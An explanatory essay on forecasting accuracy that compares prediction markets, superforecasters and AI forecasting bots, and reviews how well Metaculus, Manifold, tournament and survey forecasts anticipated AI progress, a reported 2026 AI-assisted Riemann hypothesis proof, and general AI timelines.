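Prediction markets lost their advantage over election models in the 2026 midterms. According to Morris (2026, *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*), the Times analysis found that the FiftyPlusOne model was more accurate than both Kalshi and Polymarket at almost all forecast horizons, though the markets overtook it on individual races in the final days. Morris co-wrote the post with FiftyPlusOne, which sells its forecasts.

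Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts, has compared Polymarket with its own panel of "Superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's “Most Accurate” Claim* covers forecasts of whether the US, European, British and Japanese central banks would raise, cut or hold interest rates at 25 meetings. Averaged by meeting, the panel's Brier score was 0.102, better than Polymarket's 0.126. The panel also did better on 76% of the 1,756 daily forecasts.

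Those daily forecasts cover only 25 decisions, and a central bank's decisions at successive meetings are related, so the result is modest evidence that a small, selected group can beat a real-money market on a subject where financial traders should be well informed.

AI systems now probably forecast about as well as groups of superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's own benchmark, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the leading systems may just be reusing market prices, and that many of the questions can be answered from sports databases and climate records. Either problem would make the benchmark a poor guide to how well AI systems forecast unfamiliar events with little data.

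Metaculus has run tournaments between AI systems and professional forecasters since 2024. In summer 2026, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals' lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The 95% confidence interval for the spring gap runs from a bot lead of 2.37 points to a professional lead of 4.87 (*FutureEval Spring Results*), so the teams may already have been level.

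In the summer tournament, four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot. On August 20, a bot led another Metaculus competition, the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters. In Wilson's results, the choice of which bots to combine made a large difference. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals, while a team of the ten best was almost level with them.

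## How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

Forecasts about AI have been informative, but forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve at well-defined tasks. They have tended to overestimate other things, such as the supply of computing power and public concern about AI.

### The 2023 dispute over Metaculus

In March 2023 a critic pointed out that Metaculus's Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions and called this close to random, since forecasting 50% on every question scores 0.25. Metaculus replied that the figure covered only a small subset of its AI questions. Its own analysis covered all 64 yes/no AI questions that had resolved and another 88 with numerical answers.

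| Forecast | Yes/no questions (Brier score) | Numerical questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed forecast | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The Community Prediction's skill score on the yes/no questions is 0.17 when measured against a constant forecast of 50%. A constant forecast of the base rate is harder to beat. About 37% of the yes/no questions in the critic's subset resolved Yes. If the same share of all 64 did, always forecasting that base rate would score 0.232. The skill score relative to that forecast would be about 0.11 for the Community Prediction and 0.22 for the Metaculus Prediction.

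Metaculus also ran a simulation to see how much luck could affect the score. It repeatedly drew random outcomes for all 64 questions, setting each question's chance of resolving Yes to the average probability that users had given it. This made the forecasts perfectly calibrated by design, yet they scored worse than the real score of 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The real score is therefore no evidence of poor calibration.

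Metaculus also argued that nobody can call its forecasts "near chance" if the data can't rule out perfect calibration. That doesn't follow, because a forecaster who knows almost nothing, like Forecaster A, can still be perfectly calibrated. The comparison with 0.25 is the better argument, but luck can change a score a lot over only 64 questions. A perfectly calibrated crowd that gives every event either a 70% or a 30% chance has an expected score of 0.21, about the same as the Community Prediction's. Over 64 independent questions, its actual score would fall between about 0.16 and 0.26 in 95% of cases, so it could look good or no better than always answering 50%.

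The numerical questions are stronger evidence that the forecasts beat chance. When Metaculus resampled these questions, the forecasts scored as badly as an uninformed forecast less than 0.1% of the time. However, the uninformed forecast spreads its probability evenly over a question's whole range, so it is easy to beat if the range includes values that nobody seriously expects. Metaculus also acknowledged that the Community Prediction was overconfident on the numerical questions where it scored worst, and that the Metaculus Prediction made this worse by making the forecasts more extreme.

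The questions covered what AI systems can do, but also topics such as funding for AI companies, export bans and the popularity of research fields. Metaculus warned that a good record across such a mixture doesn't guarantee that any particular forecast is accurate.

### AI markets on Manifold

Manifold offers a far larger sample. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* gives skill scores for each topic at three points in a market's lifetime, measured against the topic's base rate. A market can belong to several topics, so the rows overlap.

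| Topic | Markets | 3 days after opening | Midpoint | 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4,215 | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| AI safety | 464 | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |
| Mathematics | 400 | 0.050 | 0.092 | 0.394 |
| US politics | 6,146 | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |
| Sports | 3,412 | 0.169 | 0.287 | 0.517 |

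AI markets start out about as informative as sports markets and end up almost as informative as political ones. About 32% of the AI markets resolved Yes, so forecasting 32% for every one would give a Brier score of 0.217. The early prices score about 0.181, which is only slightly better.

These figures are rough. The analysis left out markets that lasted less than a week or attracted fewer than three traders, and nobody could have known which markets those would be when they opened. The author agreed that this was a flaw and decided to take the post down. The flaw affects every topic, so the comparison between AI and politics is probably more reliable than the scores themselves.

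The analysis also found that, across all topics, early prices in markets that resolved about a year after opening added essentially no information to the base rate. If that holds for AI, a new market about what AI will do next year deserves little weight, though it may be very informative shortly before it resolves.

### Do the errors lean one way?

In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. Prieto checked where each outcome fell in the Metaculus Prediction's probability distribution for that question. If the forecasts were unbiased, about half the outcomes should fall above the median and about a tenth in the top tenth of the distribution.

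The outcomes for all 69 questions together fit that pattern, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, though that error could easily be due to chance.

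Prieto doubts that all of these questions were good measures of AI progress. One group asked about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and short-term paper counts may depend on the timing of conference deadlines. The forecasts were also less accurate than usual for Metaculus, with an average log score of 0.70 compared with 2.17 for all its numerical questions. Spreading the probability evenly would score 0. When forecasters overestimated progress, the outcome fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th percentile and their median, so their ranges were also too narrow.

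Forecasts on an earlier set of Metaculus AI questions, from 2019 and 2020, showed no bias in either direction. Prieto's estimate for the set's 23 yes/no questions implies a recalibration slope of about 2.1, which would change a forecast of 70% to 85%. But the margin of error runs from 1.0 to 6.9, and a slope of 1.0 means no correction, so the forecasts may have needed none.

People surveyed outside the platforms also underestimated benchmark scores. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that AI systems went on to achieve.

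| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups were too optimistic about carbon capture, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Although the experts did better on AI, the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

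Four AI results are a small sample, and they aren't independent, because the same advances in language models contributed to all of them. But the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had already found the same error in an experiment that ran from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated benchmark progress at first. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

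People who already expected rapid progress have done better. Around the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to forecast the following year, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reports that half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close:

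| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

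Their forecasts of AI's effects on the world were worse. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple, when it actually grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when only about 0.6% did.

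Respondents also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three, so the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. The forecasters again underestimated what would happen, but three questions are too few to say much about their skill.

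The PNAS study of a million platform forecasts seems to contradict this, because it found that the platforms overestimated the chance of technology events. But technology covers much more than AI, and forecasters might overestimate the chance that a company will release a product by June while still underestimating how well the product will perform. The overestimates may also arise partly because forecasts are too close to 50%, as with conflict events, since only about a third of Manifold's AI markets resolve Yes.

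### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed that computer proof checkers accepted every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Days before the announcement, Metaculus' central estimate for when someone would settle the hypothesis was 2035 (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*).

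Metaculus users were not unusually slow to foresee a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. A month before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Anthropic had previously asked Claude to settle the hypothesis, and it had failed, though it found a new related result. The Metaculus estimate had already moved from the 2040s in July to 2035. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the crowd probably expected a proof somewhat before 2035, but still much later than 2026.

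This miss doesn't prove that Metaculus is miscalibrated. A median of 2035 means that forecasters gave a 50% chance to an earlier date, including some chance to 2026. If they gave 2026 a 5% chance, a proof that year would be surprising, but events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty. People also hear about the Riemann forecast because it was so far off. They rarely write about a famous problem that stays unsolved for another year, as forecasters expected.

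A run of misses in the same direction would be much stronger evidence than a single miss. If ten independent events each have a 5% chance, three or more will happen only about 1% of the time. But questions about AI aren't independent, since one unexpected advance can settle several at once, so a run of misses could come from a single mistake about the pace of AI progress. That mistake would still matter to anyone reading the next forecast, which probably relies on the same assumption. A fair count of misses would need questions chosen before their outcomes were known, including those where nothing happened.

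The Riemann proof was one of at least two mathematical results that surprised forecasters in 2026. In December 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* gave a 13% chance that AI would solve one before 2027, and by April 2026 they gave it 29%. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Alpöge had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also on Manifold's list, followed in November.

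That market had only about 20 traders, and its prices were inconsistent. In April Manifold showed a 68% chance of a solution before 2032 but only 66% before 2033, although a later deadline can't make success less likely. Sceptical forecasts had also been right until then. On Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*, a larger market with 178 traders, the price implied a 1% chance that an AI would write out a proof by the end of 2025.

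After the proof, the chance of someone resolving P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within a week on a real-money market. P versus NP is the most famous open problem in computer science. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who noticed the rise. Mowshowitz calls it an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low. A chance of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 50% is even odds, so the rise would be justified only if the week's news was at least 19 times as likely if P versus NP is resolved by then as if it isn't.

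Luck probably doesn't explain why forecasters have underestimated what AI systems can do, because Metaculus users, superforecasters and AI experts all made this kind of error on different tasks and in different years. The AI Digest survey shows that the error isn't universal, though, and forecasters may overcorrect now that the surprises are so well known.

### When will general AI arrive?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can match humans at most intellectual tasks. Forecasts of when it will arrive can't be scored until it does or their deadlines pass. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* therefore recommends tracking how well forecasters predict AI milestones six to 24 months away and giving more weight to those who do well.

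So far, the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts has done little to show whose long-term views are right. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests this is partly because people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about how much those scores matter. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no relationship between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, including human extinction.

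Forecasting questions also define general AI differently, so someone could give very different dates for them without contradicting themselves. Metaculus' main question is when someone will announce the first general AI system, and its criteria include assembling a complicated model car from instructions. An AI that could do any office job but couldn't control a robot well enough to build the car would not count. The AI Digest survey instead asked about machines that do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". A question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

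*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of why that attempt failed. It argues that a forecast date is meaningful only if the target has a workable definition and the underlying measurements are comparable over time. Even a definition precise enough to resolve the forecast without dispute can miss what readers care about, as the model car example shows.

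In 2020 Metaculus' median date for general AI was several decades away. By 2023, after the release of GPT-4, it had moved to the early 2030s. Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something surprising, so a change this large is a problem only if they could have predicted it. If a forecaster gives general AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2040 but expects to say 50% next year, she already has reason to say 50% now. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold next year, weighted by how likely each one is.

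This rule applies to the probability of an event by a fixed deadline, not to the median date. If general AI had a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, the median would always be about 13.5 years away, so it would move one year later for every year in which nothing happened. Metaculus' median moved earlier instead, so forecasters must have changed their view of how fast AI was progressing. If they moved to earlier dates after each advance, they were probably reacting too little each time. Users who leave old forecasts in place add to this effect, because the median keeps moving as they return and update their forecasts, long after the news that changed their minds.

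A single large revision is easier to defend. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Until then, even its most bullish author had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes the change mainly to a new estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. If the group could not have anticipated that estimate, sound forecasting would produce this kind of jump.

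Forecasters also have weak incentives to predict general AI accurately. A Metaculus user who gives a careful answer may wait decades for the score. On a real-money market, general AI could also reduce the value of the winnings, either by making everyone so rich that a few extra dollars hardly matter or by causing a catastrophe in which nobody can collect.

Suppose traders agree that general AI has a 50% chance of arriving by the deadline, but would value a dollar half as much if it did. A Yes contract, which pays $1 if general AI arrives in time, is then worth 25 cents to them, and a No contract, which pays $1 if it doesn't, is worth 50 cents. Traders would be willing to buy either side only when Yes costs half as much as No, so the prices would be about 33 and 67 cents. The market would show about a 33% chance even though every trader believed the chance was 50%.
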